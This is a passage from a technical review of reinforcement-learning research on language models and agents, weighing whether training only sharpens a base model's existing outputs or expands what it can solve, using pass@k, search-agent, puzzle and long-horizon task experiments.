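| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 47.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |

All three models trained on F and G performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any held-out problem in 64 attempts. Both Qwen models still scored zero after reinforcement learning, but a hundred examples of combinations were enough for them to start improving.

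Gemma improved without such examples. Qu later found that the model had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough for GRPO to improve the model, which came to solve about half of the held-out problems. A model with a pass@64 of zero on a test set may therefore still produce some correct answers to reward during training.

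The tests of individual steps were less informative. Models trained on G only within the 300 combinations scored close to zero on G alone, but they used it correctly in some full solutions and improved with reinforcement learning. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already predicts.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL*, reached a similar conclusion by controlling every stage of training. According to the newsletter article *The RL Training Recipe*, they pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on synthetic mathematics problems and measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were at the "edge of competence", hard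 for the model but not out of reach. The model could apply a skill in a new kind of story problem only if it had had at least a little exposure to that kind in pretraining.

They also studied mid-training, which is further training on selected data before reinforcement learning. Qu reports that moving part of a fixed computing budget to mid-training substantially improved later generalisation, and suggests that it should aim to make complete solutions reachable. Rewards for intermediate steps may not do this. The *Reproduction logbook*, an entry in a reproducibility challenge, checked the released results of Zhang, Neubig and Yue and found that on the hardest problems such rewards reduced shortcuts but lowered pass@128 from 42.8% to 3.1% or less.

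### What the reweighting formula leaves out

The exact reweighting formula applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't change the responses to prompts outside the training set. Any improvement on held-out problems must therefore come from the parameters that all prompts share.

For a small policy-gradient step on response y to prompt x, the effect on another response y′ to prompt x′ is approximately

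change in log π(y′|x′) = η · A · [∇ log π(y|x) · ∇ log π(y′|x′)]

where η is the step size, A is the advantage of y, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The product in brackets is positive if the parameter changes that make y more likely also make y′ more likely. If every response had its own parameters, the product would be zero for different prompts.

A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right with probability 0.3, whatever the problem. It then solves two-step problems 9% of the time and ten-step problems about six times in a million. If training on two-step problems alone raises their success rate to 90%, each step must now succeed with probability 0.95. The success rate on ten-step problems then rises to 59%, without the model having to solve any of them during training.

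The transfer in Yuan and colleagues' experiments was weaker. The success rate on combinations of two functions was 64%. If every function were equally reliable, the rate would be about 51% on combinations of three and 41% on combinations of four, but it was about 27% and 15%. Longer strings may explain part of the shortfall. Fan and colleagues suggest that shared parameters can also do harm, since making one answer more likely can make correct answers to related problems less likely.

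Repeated updates add to the effect because each new batch comes from the changed policy. In the example, only about one in 21,000 groups of eight attempts at a ten-step problem would initially contain a success. After training on two-step problems, almost every group would contain one, so GRPO could start to reinforce complete ten-step solutions. Training can therefore require less exploration than in the worst case, where learning to solve some problems doesn't help the model solve others. The example also suggests why long runs on problems of mixed difficulty, such as ProRL, might achieve more than short runs on hard problems alone.

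Chess is a less artificial setting where the pretraining data are still known. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models on human games, taught them to write out reasoning, and then ran reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning amplified correct moves that the model already preferred, while on hard ones it raised the probability of correct moves that had been nearly absent. But a chess position usually has only a few dozen legal moves, so sampling finds a rare move much more easily than a rare solution with many steps.

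### What each side would count as new

Proponents of sharpening can reply that the parts were already present. The grammar model had been trained on every contraction, and Llama had learned every function. Where complete solutions never appeared, as in Qu's Qwen models, reinforcement learning achieved nothing. Qu also cites experiments in which Zhao and colleagues controlled the mixture of pretraining data and found that reinforcement learning concentrated the model's outputs on patterns the mixture had established. In the simplified example, too, training only makes a common step more common. Reweighting can therefore fairly describe each step even when it greatly underestimates the change in complete solutions.

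This reply changes the claim by changing what counts as new. By the measure that both Yue et al. and Wu et al. used, the hardest grammar problems count as new at a budget of 1,024 attempts. If only a new primitive step counts, none of these experiments shows reinforcement learning creating one. But by that standard, most new mathematical proofs wouldn't count as new either, since they combine familiar inferences.

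Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that combines existing abilities to solve previously unsolvable problems. Any successful new combination therefore counts as a new skill, so their disagreement with the sharpening side is partly about words. But they also found that practice on combinations of two improved performance on combinations of three, four and five.

Both sides might accept a test of whether reinforcement learning can discover one contraction rule from the final reward when that rule was left out of pretraining. In the grammar, a string can contract to only 20 possible symbols, so a model could find the missing rule by trying them at random. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning can acquire primitive skills and their combinations together, without supervised training on the primitives.

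## A search agent measured by attempts and by depth

In the grammar and string experiments, the model had everything it needed before it began to write. An agent with a search tool can get new information partway through a task and use it to decide what to search for next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning can therefore do more for agents than for mathematics. Their trained agent's lead over its base model grew with the number of attempts, but at 64 attempts it had solved only four more questions in a hundred. Other studies disagree on whether trained agents stay ahead over many attempts.

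### Why an agent needs a second budget

Pass@k accounts for the number of attempts but not for how long each one may run. PASS@(k,T) is the probability that at least one of k trajectories succeeds when each may use the tool at most T times. A trajectory is one complete run, including the searches and their results. The estimator is the same as for pass@k, except that c is the number of successes among n trajectories run with the limit T. At T = 0 the agent must answer from memory, and the measure is ordinary pass@k.

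Zhai and colleagues give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. An agent can search for the film, read the director's name, and then search for the director. With only one search per attempt, it learns the name but can't search for it, and the next attempt starts without the name. Zhai and colleagues conclude that no amount of resampling with single searches can replace the second search.

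The exception is an agent that guesses the name. If it picks at random from 1,000 directors, and searching for the right one always gives the answer, at least one of 64 single-search attempts will succeed about 6% of the time. The barrier is therefore one of effective support. It was low in this experiment, where the base agent solved 67 of the 100 questions of this kind with one search per attempt and 77 when it could search five times. The search tool chose from only ten paragraphs per question, so a query made from the question's own words may often have found the paragraph with the answer.

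### The experiment

All the agents started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The search questions came from HotPotQA, a dataset of questions that draw on two paragraphs. Comparison questions name both things to look up, so the two searches are independent. Bridge questions, like the one about the director, require a search that depends on an earlier result. The test had 100 questions of each kind. As a control, it also had 100 mathematics problems, which the agents attempted without the search tool.

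Zhai and colleagues trained agents on 200 other questions, half of each kind. One agent learned through GRPO, with groups of eight trajectories, up to five searches per trajectory, and a reward of 1 for matching the known answer. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning on one demonstration per question, assembled from the dataset's notes on where the evidence was. They drew 64 trajectories per problem from each agent at each of five search limits (0, 1, 2, 3 and 5). The table shows how many problems each agent solved at least once with up to five searches, or with none for mathematics.

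| Problems (100 of each) | Base | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Won / lost by reinforcement learning against the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 / 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 / 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 / 1 |

### Five questions won and one lost

The base agent and the one trained with reinforcement learning got different results on six bridge questions. If training had made no difference, each of the six would be equally likely to favour either agent, and a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time (an exact two-sided sign test). The agents' results also differed on six problems in the mathematics control, even though training included no mathematics, which shows how easily such differences arise.

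The counts are identical for comparison and bridge questions, although Zhai and colleagues call the gain small on the first and substantial on the second. Together there are ten wins and two losses, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence that training helped with search questions in general, weakened because nobody planned the pooling in advance. It gives no reason to think that training helped more when searches depended on each other.

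The results at different depths also suggest that training did not mainly teach the agent to chain searches. If it had, the trained agent's lead should have grown with depth. With 64 attempts at bridge questions and limits of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 searches, it led by 6, 4, 4, 2 and 4 questions respectively. Zhai and colleagues report that both agents level off at two searches. The best evidence for better chaining comes from their reading of the five questions the trained agent won. In each, the base agent found a paragraph with the connecting name but failed to turn it into the right second search, whereas the trained agent copied the name directly.

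Their formal definition of expansion requires a problem that the base agent cannot solve in any number of attempts. No such problem exists, because the base agent gives every possible response a nonzero probability. They instead measured success within 64 attempts. After 64 failures, the 95% upper bound on the base agent's success rate is still about 4.6%. If training raises the success rate on a question from 0.5% to 3%, the chance of solving it within 64 attempts rises from 27% to 86%, and the improvement could easily look like a new capability.

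The count of 81 is also unstable. In the same training run, 150 steps earlier, the agent had solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the base agent. Zhai and colleagues also simulated repeat experiments by drawing 64 new outcomes per question from the observed success rates. The trained agent's total averaged 77.2, with a 95% interval from 74 to 80, just below the reported 81. A simulated total can fall below 81 but never exceed it, because a question with no observed success keeps a success rate of zero. A question solved once in 64 attempts goes unsolved in 37% of the simulations, so several of the 81 were probably solved only once or twice.

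Zhai and colleagues emphasize the shape of the curves more. The base agent answered 36.3% of bridge questions correctly in a single attempt, and the trained agent 33.5%. The curves crossed at about four attempts, and the trained agent's lead was largest at 64. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues interpret their result as a trade of some reliability for new capability, but more varied searches could also produce this pattern, as raising the sampling temperature often does. The trained agent's searches were more varied than the base agent's. Zhai and colleagues tested only one temperature, and they list a temperature sweep among the most important next experiments.

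The search limit can change which agent scores higher in a single attempt. On comparison questions, the base agent's accuracy fell from 31.6% with a limit of two searches to 18.6% with a limit of five, while the trained agent's fell only from 29.9% to 27.8%. Training therefore appears to lower accuracy by about 2 points when the limit is two and raise it by about 9 when the limit is five. Zhai and colleagues prove that PASS@(k,T) cannot fall as T rises, because an agent can leave its extra searches unused. The proof assumes that a higher limit doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but here it evidently did.

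### The contrast with supervised training

The firmest result comes from comparing the two trained agents. The reinforcement learning agent solved nine bridge questions that the supervised agent missed, and the supervised agent solved one that the reinforcement learning agent missed. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. The supervised agent also missed seven bridge questions that the base agent had solved and solved three that the base agent had missed, but that difference alone could easily be chance.

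Zhai and colleagues attribute the nine-to-one split to the agent's own exploration, since both methods used the same 200 questions. But reinforcement learning ran for about 55 hours and generated 16,000 trajectories, while supervised training made three passes over 200 demonstrations in about 12 minutes. The demonstrations also followed a fixed template that the model had not written. Training a third agent to imitate its own successful trajectories, in the way Li and Liu recommend, would show how much of the difference comes from the source of the examples.

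### Old strategies and new answers

To find out what training had changed, Zhai and colleagues measured the base model's perplexity on 200 successful trajectories from the trained agent, where lower perplexity means more predictable text. It was 2.07 on the search queries and 3.08 on the reasoning between them. They conclude that the novelty lies in how the agent reasons about what it finds. However, queries often reuse words from the question, so they may be easier to predict regardless of which model wrote them. The ratio is almost the same for the supervised agent's trajectories (2.73 and 3.93), which suggests that much of the gap comes from the type of text.

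In 64 trajectories per bridge question, the base agent produced an average of 40.1 different sequences of queries, the agent trained with reinforcement learning 45.5, and the supervised agent 14.7. This is good evidence that supervised training narrowed the agent's searches. The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. Although 83.9% of that agent's sequences did not appear in the base agent's sample, a second sample from the base agent might also contain many new sequences, since most of its sequences already differed from one another. The count also treats a reworded query as a new strategy.

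The remaining test swapped parts of the two agents. Zhai and colleagues took the queries and results from a successful trajectory, removed the reasoning, and asked one of the models to answer from them. With the base agent's searches, the base model answered 10 of 77 questions correctly and the trained model 11. With the trained agent's searches, each model answered 12 of 81 correctly. These differences are too small to show whether better searches or better reasoning produced the gain. All four scores are also very low, even though every set of search results came from a trajectory that had reached the right answer, so the changed prompt probably had a larger effect than the choice of model.

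*KARL* (2026) gives stronger evidence that training can improve how an agent uses what it finds. It describes a search agent made by training GLM 4.5 Air with reinforcement learning. On 87 questions for which both models had retrieved all the necessary documents, the base model answered correctly in 53% of its runs and the trained model in 71%. The trained model also made 32 searches per run, compared with 91 for the base model.

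Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning reweighted the base agent's existing strategies towards those that more often lead to correct answers. Reweighting could easily account for the newly solved questions. Raising a success rate from 0.5% to 3% multiplies the odds by about six, a change of only 1.8 nats in the log-odds. The policy's estimated divergence from the base model during training was larger, at roughly 4 to 15 nats per trajectory. The result can therefore count as expansion when judged by the problems solved and as sharpening when judged by the strategies used.

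### Other agents over many attempts

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite result. It compared 14 pretrained models with their released, post-trained versions on three benchmarks that require several rounds of tool use. The pretrained models got a simple prompt and a lenient parser for their tool calls, because without these they often failed on formatting. The post-trained versions did better on the first attempt, but the pretrained models often overtook them within 128 attempts. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, post-training raised the share of tasks that Gemma-4-31B solved every time from zero to 26.0%, but lowered the share that it solved at least once from 87.6% to 56.0%.

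Oh and colleagues summarise such losses with a "sharpening tax". For each model and a budget of K attempts, they average the gap between pass@K and pass@k over all smaller k, then divide by the model's single-attempt failure rate. The tax is the base model's result minus the post-trained model's. At 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The tax can be positive even if the base model never overtakes its trained version. For example, if the base model scores 20% with one attempt and 36% with two, and the trained model scores 60% and 64%, the tax is 0.16/0.80 − 0.04/0.40 = 0.10.

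The released models had also been through other kinds of post-training, and their developers have not fully disclosed the recipes. A smaller experiment by Oh and colleagues isolates reinforcement learning better. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Zhai and colleagues used, on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over five training runs. The adaptive version of training raised the sampling temperature on tasks the agent usually failed and lowered it on tasks it usually solved.

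| Agent | Sokoban, 1 / 128 attempts | FrozenLake, 1 / 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.7 / 76.6 | 26.3 / 89.1 |
| GRPO | 36.5 / 55.3 | 63.4 / 77.8 |
| GRPO with adaptive temperature | 39.1 / 72.5 | 67.3 / 81.2 |

Training clearly reduced the number of puzzles solved within 128 attempts, and the adaptive temperature recovered part of the loss. Some of the base agent's successes may be luck, because an aimless route across a small grid sometimes reaches the goal. The results still show that trained agents can do worse than their base agents over many attempts, even when they interact with an environment.

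Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, agree with Zhai and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on FrozenLake, programming with test feedback, database queries and other tool use. The trained agents stayed ahead of their base models at every number of attempts up to 128, and also on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The FrozenLake result contradicts that of Oh and colleagues. The two studies used different base models, and Zhu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and discarded the least likely tokens. Such settings limit the variety that a base model needs to benefit from many attempts, but nobody has tested whether they explain the disagreement.

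*KARL* also reports progress on questions that its base model had failed. Of the failed questions on which the base model averaged 150 to 200 steps, more than 20% became solvable at least some of the time after training. These were synthetic training questions, and each was attempted only 16 times, so some would look newly solvable by chance.

Depth matters much more in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues than in those of Zhai and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved within eight attempts, before and after GRPO, with a quarter of the usual turns and with the full number.

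| Task (maximum turns) | Quarter of the turns | All the turns |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3 → 28.7 | 61.6 → 72.4 |
| Programming (10) | 34.0 → 29.2 | 48.3 → 59.0 |
| Tool use (24) | 3.0 → 2.5 | 26.4 → 30.2 |
| Database queries (10) | 23.1 → 23.1 | 33.5 → 46.0 |

With few turns, training did not help and sometimes hurt performance. This is partly due to the training recipe, since agents trained with a varying turn limit outperformed the base model at both settings. To see where the gains came from, Zhu and colleagues put both models in the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained model's action was better in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of FrozenLake situations. After a deliberately inserted error, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Recovering from an error takes extra turns, which may be why the trained agents needed a generous limit.

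Zhu and colleagues also found that on Terminal-Bench the base model assigned the trained agent's individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own. But the trained agent's successful trajectories were far more probable under the trained model than under the base model, with an average log-ratio of about 228 nats. That figure covers the exact wording of every turn, so it greatly overstates how rare the underlying plan was. Still, the result resembles that of the token-swapping experiments, where individually plausible choices produced an improbable sequence.

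## Long tasks and large training runs

Zhai and colleagues allowed their agents at most five searches per question, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before anyone scores its work. Over that many steps, small improvements in each step multiply into a very large improvement in the whole task, and several assumptions behind the reweighting formula fail.

### How small gains compound

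Suppose every step of a task must succeed, and each step has the same chance of success. The table gives the chance of completing the task.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 7 in a trillion |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

If training raises the success rate per step from 95% to 99%, each correct step becomes only 4% more probable, but getting all 500 steps of a task right becomes about 900 million times more probable.

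The same training can look like sharpening or like a new ability, depending on the length of the task. With 1,000 attempts at a 100-step task, the base model succeeds at least once 99.7% of the time, so it catches up with the trained model. With 1,000 attempts at a 500-step task, the trained model almost always succeeds at least once, while the base model's chance of doing so is about 7 in a billion. The base model would need about 95 billion attempts for an even chance.

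If a developer trains this base model only on 500-step tasks and scores only the finished result, the model will never produce a success to learn from. Training can still reach the 99% level by other routes, such as practice on shorter tasks. Saying that the base model "could already do" the 500-step task would then be true but would predict very little. An evaluator who sampled the base model 1,000 times would see only failures, and could not tell from those scores whether training could ever make the task solvable. The evaluator would learn much more from the success rate per step, if someone can score the steps separately.

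Errors usually compound less severely than this in real tasks. An agent that notices and repairs 80% of its mistakes raises its success rate per step from 95% to 99%, and Zhu and colleagues found that training helped most after an error. Difficulty also varies between tasks. If half the tasks have steps that succeed 99% of the time and the other half 91%, the average per step is still 95%, but the base model completes 18% of 100-step tasks instead of 0.6%. With 1,000 attempts at each 500-step task, it would solve nearly all of the easier half and none of the harder half. A developer therefore can't calculate the size of the jump from an average success rate alone.

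### What breaks the reweighting assumptions

The simplest way around the missing signal is to train on short tasks first. With a 95% success rate per step, the base model completes 60% of ten-step tasks, so almost every group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures. If training on these raises the rate per step to 99%, the model completes 37% of 100-step tasks and can learn from those. If training on those raises the rate to 99.9%, it completes 61% of 500-step tasks. The model never has to find a rare success. This assumes that what the model learns on short tasks carries over fully to long ones through shared parameters. In the string experiments of Yuan, Chen and colleagues, it carried over only partly.

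Rewards for intermediate steps reduce the search further, from exponential in the length of the answer to roughly proportional to it in the theorem of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu. Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolVerse*, apply the idea to agents with many tools. They generate tasks from a graph of which tools depend on which others, so every task comes with a known set of correct tool calls. A turn earns 1 if the agent makes all the calls required at that point, with the right arguments, and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is

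local advantage + 0.5 × future advantage

where the local part compares the turn's reward with the same turn in the other runs of the group. The future part makes the same comparison for the discounted rewards of later turns, but counts them only if the current turn was correct. An agent that gets the first four turns right and the fifth wrong can therefore get credit for the first four. With an outcome reward, GRPO would score it the same as an agent that failed at once.

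The known tool calls give the learner far more information than a pass or fail would. However, Zhou and colleagues discard any task that Qwen3-32B fails in all eight attempts, and they chose that model because it performs similarly to the ones they train. A comparable model could therefore already sometimes solve each of the remaining tasks.

Like the search agents, a coding agent gets information from its environment, including compiler errors, test results and file contents. It can therefore act on facts that the base model would be very unlikely to generate on its own, whereas under the sharpening hypothesis, everything that training amplifies comes from the base model's distribution.

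The environment also complicates the formula, because the policy can't change how the environment responds. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action that always earns 0.5 and a gamble that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the base model picks each equally often. The average rewards are equal, so the best policy under the KL-penalised objective still picks each half the time. But if we multiply the probability of each of the base agent's complete runs by e^(r/β), with β = 0.1, gambles make up 98.7% of the resulting distribution, and nearly all of them win. No policy can produce that distribution, since half of all gambles lose. Reweighting complete runs gives the right optimum when the environment is deterministic, but when outcomes depend on chance, the policy has to weigh each action by its expected result.

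Long tasks also take a trained agent to situations that the base model almost never reaches. With a 95% chance of success at each step, the base model gets through 400 steps without an error about once in a billion runs. At 99%, the trained model does so in 1.8% of its runs and can start to learn what to do next. The base model still assigns probabilities to actions there, but its own runs provide no evidence about how good they are. Researchers could test this by stopping a successful trained agent partway and letting the base model continue. If the base model usually finished the task, training would mainly have taught the agent to get that far. Zhu and colleagues made a similar comparison, but only for the next action.

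The KL penalty is less of an obstacle than the lack of successes. At β = 0.1, three rounds of exact optimisation, with the reference reset to the current model after each round, would raise the success rate on the 500-step task from 7 in a trillion to 99%. But actual training has to sample a success before it can reinforce one, and at the starting rate it would never sample the first.

### Replacing the history with the current state

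*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) attributes the problem to the model's input at each decision. A language model usually conditions on everything it has written so far. Programs that learned to play board games instead use the current position, which is a Markov state, meaning it contains everything from the past that matters for future decisions.

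A task can have far more sequences of moves than states. A puzzle with ten empty cells, filled in correctly in any order, has 1,024 possible boards but about 9.9 million possible sequences of moves. A model that reads the board has to learn what to do on each board only once, while one that reads the moves has to learn that all the sequences leading to the same board call for the same decision.

Yuan and Xie turn this into a bound on how far training falls short of the best policy. Let d_h(s, a) be the probability that a policy is in state s at step h and takes action a, and let d\*_h be the same quantity for the best policy. For a task of H steps, the shortfall is at most

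H · ε_opt + H · √(max E[(d\*_h / d_h)²]) · ε_stat

where ε_opt measures imperfect optimisation and ε_stat the error in the estimated advantages. The average is over the current policy's own behaviour, and the maximum is over steps and rounds of training. For a model that reads the moves, the same bound applies with complete histories in place of states, and in the worst case the ratio then grows exponentially with H.

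They describe this as a way past the lower bound of Foster and colleagues, which implies that rare solutions are hard to find. This claim is too strong, because a small number of states does not guarantee a small ratio. Their example is a lock with ten states in a row, where a correct action moves the agent forward and a wrong one sends it back to the start. An agent that acts at random is in the tenth state on its tenth move once in 512 runs, whether it reads the state or the history. Reading the state makes it much easier for the agent to learn from what it has seen, but no easier to reach the tenth state by chance. In their experiment with small neural networks, the agent that read the state solved the lock within 30,000 training steps, while the one that read its past actions had not reached the end after 800,000.

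If the model has to rely on a predicted state, the bound gains a term of 2H³ · ε_P, where H is the number of steps and ε_P is the predictor's error rate. The maximum reward is 1 per step, so no policy can fall short by more than H. At 100 steps, this term alone reaches that largest possible shortfall unless the predictor errs less than once in 20,000 predictions, so the guarantee requires a very accurate predictor on long tasks.

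They tested the proposal on Sudoku, Futoshiki (a number puzzle with inequality signs) and Sokoban. They first taught each model the task by supervised training, then used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle. For Qwen3-4B, the table shows the average percentage of attempts that succeeded and the percentage of puzzles solved within 128 attempts.

| What the model reads | Stage | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
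|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting board and moves | Before GRPO | 16.1 / 98 | 0.2 / 22 | 0.0 / 5 |
| | After GRPO | 93.5 / 97 | 2.3 / 4 | 0.1 / 7 |
| Current board only | Before GRPO | 34.2 / 100 | 0.4 / 28 | 0.1 / 11 |
| | After GRPO | 97.1 / 98 | 76.1 / 81 | 75.0 / 85 |
| All boards and moves | Before GRPO | 8.6 / 96 | 1.4 / 61 | 0.3 / 20 |
| | After GRPO | 91.1 / 96 | 57.4 / 67 | 44.4 / 55 |

On Sokoban and Futoshiki, training with the current board greatly raised the share of puzzles solved within 128 attempts, which simple sharpening would not predict at that budget. On Futoshiki puzzles harder than any in training, the share rose from 0 to 53%. On Sudoku, which the model could already solve with enough attempts, the share fell slightly. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the share also fell slightly on ordinary Futoshiki, from a starting point of 98%. As in the string experiments,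 the gains came mainly where the model had room to improve.

Most of the advantage came from giving the models the board. Models given every board and every move did far better than those given only the moves, and removing the history added another 19 points on Sokoban and 31 on Futoshiki.

The comparison also puts the ordinary models at a disadvantage, because Yuan and Xie made every model output its next move with no written reasoning. They explain that models allowed to reason tend to work out future boards, which would have made the comparison less clear. An ordinary reasoning model can therefore supply part of the missing state itself, and a coding agent can reopen a file to see its current contents. The results show that a model learns badly when it has to reconstruct the board from a list of moves without writing out its reasoning. They are weaker evidence that the usual form of training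 has a ceiling.

Another of their experiments suggests that the reward matters. They replaced GRPO's estimate of each response's advantage with the true advantage of every move, which an algorithm can compute for these puzzles. Qwen3-4B, still reading only the starting board and moves, then scored 54.8% on Futoshiki instead of 0.1%, even without the supervised training. When given the current board, it scored 64.8%. For this model and puzzle, information about which moves were good made up for most of the loss from not seeing the current board.

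### A recipe for tasks the base model fails

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, studied TravelPlanner, a task where the base models almost never succeeded. The agent searches a database of flights, hotels and restaurants, then writes an itinerary that must satisfy every constraint, including budget and common sense.

They used a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, to plan 5,000 trips and trained their own models on 1,198 of its successful runs. They then ran GRPO on 1,000 other requests, with eight runs per request and no KL penalty. They compared four rewards, including one that counted only complete success, a dense one that added up partial scores, and a staged one that began as the dense reward and ended by counting only complete success. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test requests that each model satisfied.

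| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | Base | After imitation | GRPO, complete success only | GRPO, best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.0 | 6.9 | 33.8 | 34.9 (staged) |
| 3B | 0.0 | 12.2 | 46.6 | 49.9 (staged) |
| 7B | 0.1 | 19.7 | 60.9 | 62.8 (dense) |

From these results they conclude that rewarding only the outcome is insufficient for long tasks. The table supports a milder conclusion, since the outcome reward came within 1 to 3 points of the best reward at every size, and with 1,000 test requests, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points per score. The imitation stage explains why the outcome reward worked so well. If all requests are equally hard, a group of eight runs contains a success less than 1% of the time at a success rate of 0.1%, 44% of the time at 6.9%, and 83% of the time at 19.7%.

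The mix of training requests mattered more than the reward. The 3B model reached 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests, 45.3% on easy ones alone and 25.9% on hard ones alone. Wu, Sun and colleagues call the last result a collapse, although it is still more than twice the model's starting score of 12.2%. They attribute it to how rarely runs succeed on hard requests, as the arithmetic of short and long tasks would suggest. Doubling the number of requests to 2,000 added less than a percentage point and lowered accuracy on unrelated search questions from 35.0% to 32.2%. Random tool failures during training did little harm at rates up to 5% but clear harm at 10%.

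The experiment can't settle whether reinforcement learning went beyond the base model. The first successes came from a stronger model, and the scores are for single attempts, so they don't show how many requests the base models would satisfy in 1,000 tries. The tasks were also much shorter than those of current coding agents: the demonstrations averaged 9.2 tool calls. The practical lesson is to raise a near-zero success rate by other means before relying on outcome rewards.

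### One bit per run

An argument from information theory suggests that reinforcement learning on long tasks can teach a model very little. If a run can only pass or fail, the result carries at most one bit, and it carries a full bit only when the two are equally likely. For a success rate p, the average is

p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p))

At a success rate of 0.6%, each result provides about 0.05 bits of information on average, because nearly every result is the expected failure. At a success rate of 7 in a trillion, the average is less than a billionth of a bit.

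In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares this with pretraining. He estimates that a model can learn about 3 bits from each token of text during most of pretraining. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives one pass-or-fail result, and he guesses that an agent working on the hardest software tasks of the time wrote about a million. He concludes that reinforcement learning yields 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining for the same amount of computing.

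By his figures, a trillion tokens of pretraining text could convey about 375 gigabytes of information. A million runs of a million tokens each contain the same number of tokens, but their pass/fail results could convey at most 125 kilobytes, about as much as a short book. If that is right, such rewards can't teach a model a large body of facts, and most of a trained agent's knowledge has to come from somewhere else, which favours the sharpening hypothesis.

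But a few bits can change behaviour a lot. Twenty bits are enough to pick one strategy out of a million, if the model can already express all of them. Programs that learned Go also received at most one bit from the result of each game, yet became far better than any human player, because they could work out the consequences of rules they already had. Bits measure how much information a result provides about the world outside the model, which is a poor guide to how much more difficult the model's tasks can be afterwards. In the compounding example, raising the reliability of one general habit, such as checking each step, from 95% to 99% would require little information and would multiply the success rate on 500-step tasks by 900 million.

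The one-bit limit also applies only to the reward. A trajectory with a thousand lines of test output contains much more information from outside the model. With GRPO, that information affects training only if the runs in a group earn different rewards. The update then makes particular reactions to particular test outputs more or less likely, and the model could learn more than one bit from it.

Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may not learn everything available from either source. He adds that graded scores for partial success could carry more than one bit, and that much of the text on the internet is of little value, whereas a task's result is almost always relevant to that task. His best guess is that reinforcement learning produces deep skill in the areas developers train on and fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. The fall in accuracy on search questions after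 extra TravelPlanner training fits this, but it is a single small case.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord makes a related argument that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning is needed to match the gain from 100 times more computing when the model is used. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that he read this ratio from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and that better algorithms can make training much more productive. It agrees that trained models gain largely by making good use of longer outputs.

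The same reply makes a claim about sharpening that goes beyond what most of the experiments show. It says that more reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they could not do before, no matter how much computation they used when run. Its examples include many of the software tasks used by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. It reports no test with a stated number of attempts. The claim is plausible for any practical number of attempts, because the chances of success at each step multiply over a long task, but it is false for an unlimited number, because a model gives every possible output a nonzero probability.

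### How much of the computing goes into reinforcement learning

Most experiments on sharpening used short training runs on small models, so their results may not apply to models that developers train for much longer. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, has published some of the few figures available on longer training. According to its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor trained this coding model from the same pretrained model as its predecessor, but with 20 times more reinforcement learning. Training after the pretraining stage used more computing than pretraining itself.

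For a later model, Cursor's Chinese-language page *介绍 Composer 2.5* gives a share of 85% for "additional training and RL", so the figure covers more than reinforcement learning. Composer 2.5 starts from Kimi K2.5, the same open model as Composer 2. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes a stage of continued pretraining on code before reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't tell from the 85% how much went to continued pretraining and how much to reinforcement learning.

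At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart that suggested it had used roughly equal compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning, but the chart had no numbers. There appears to be no public figure for this split in the newest closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

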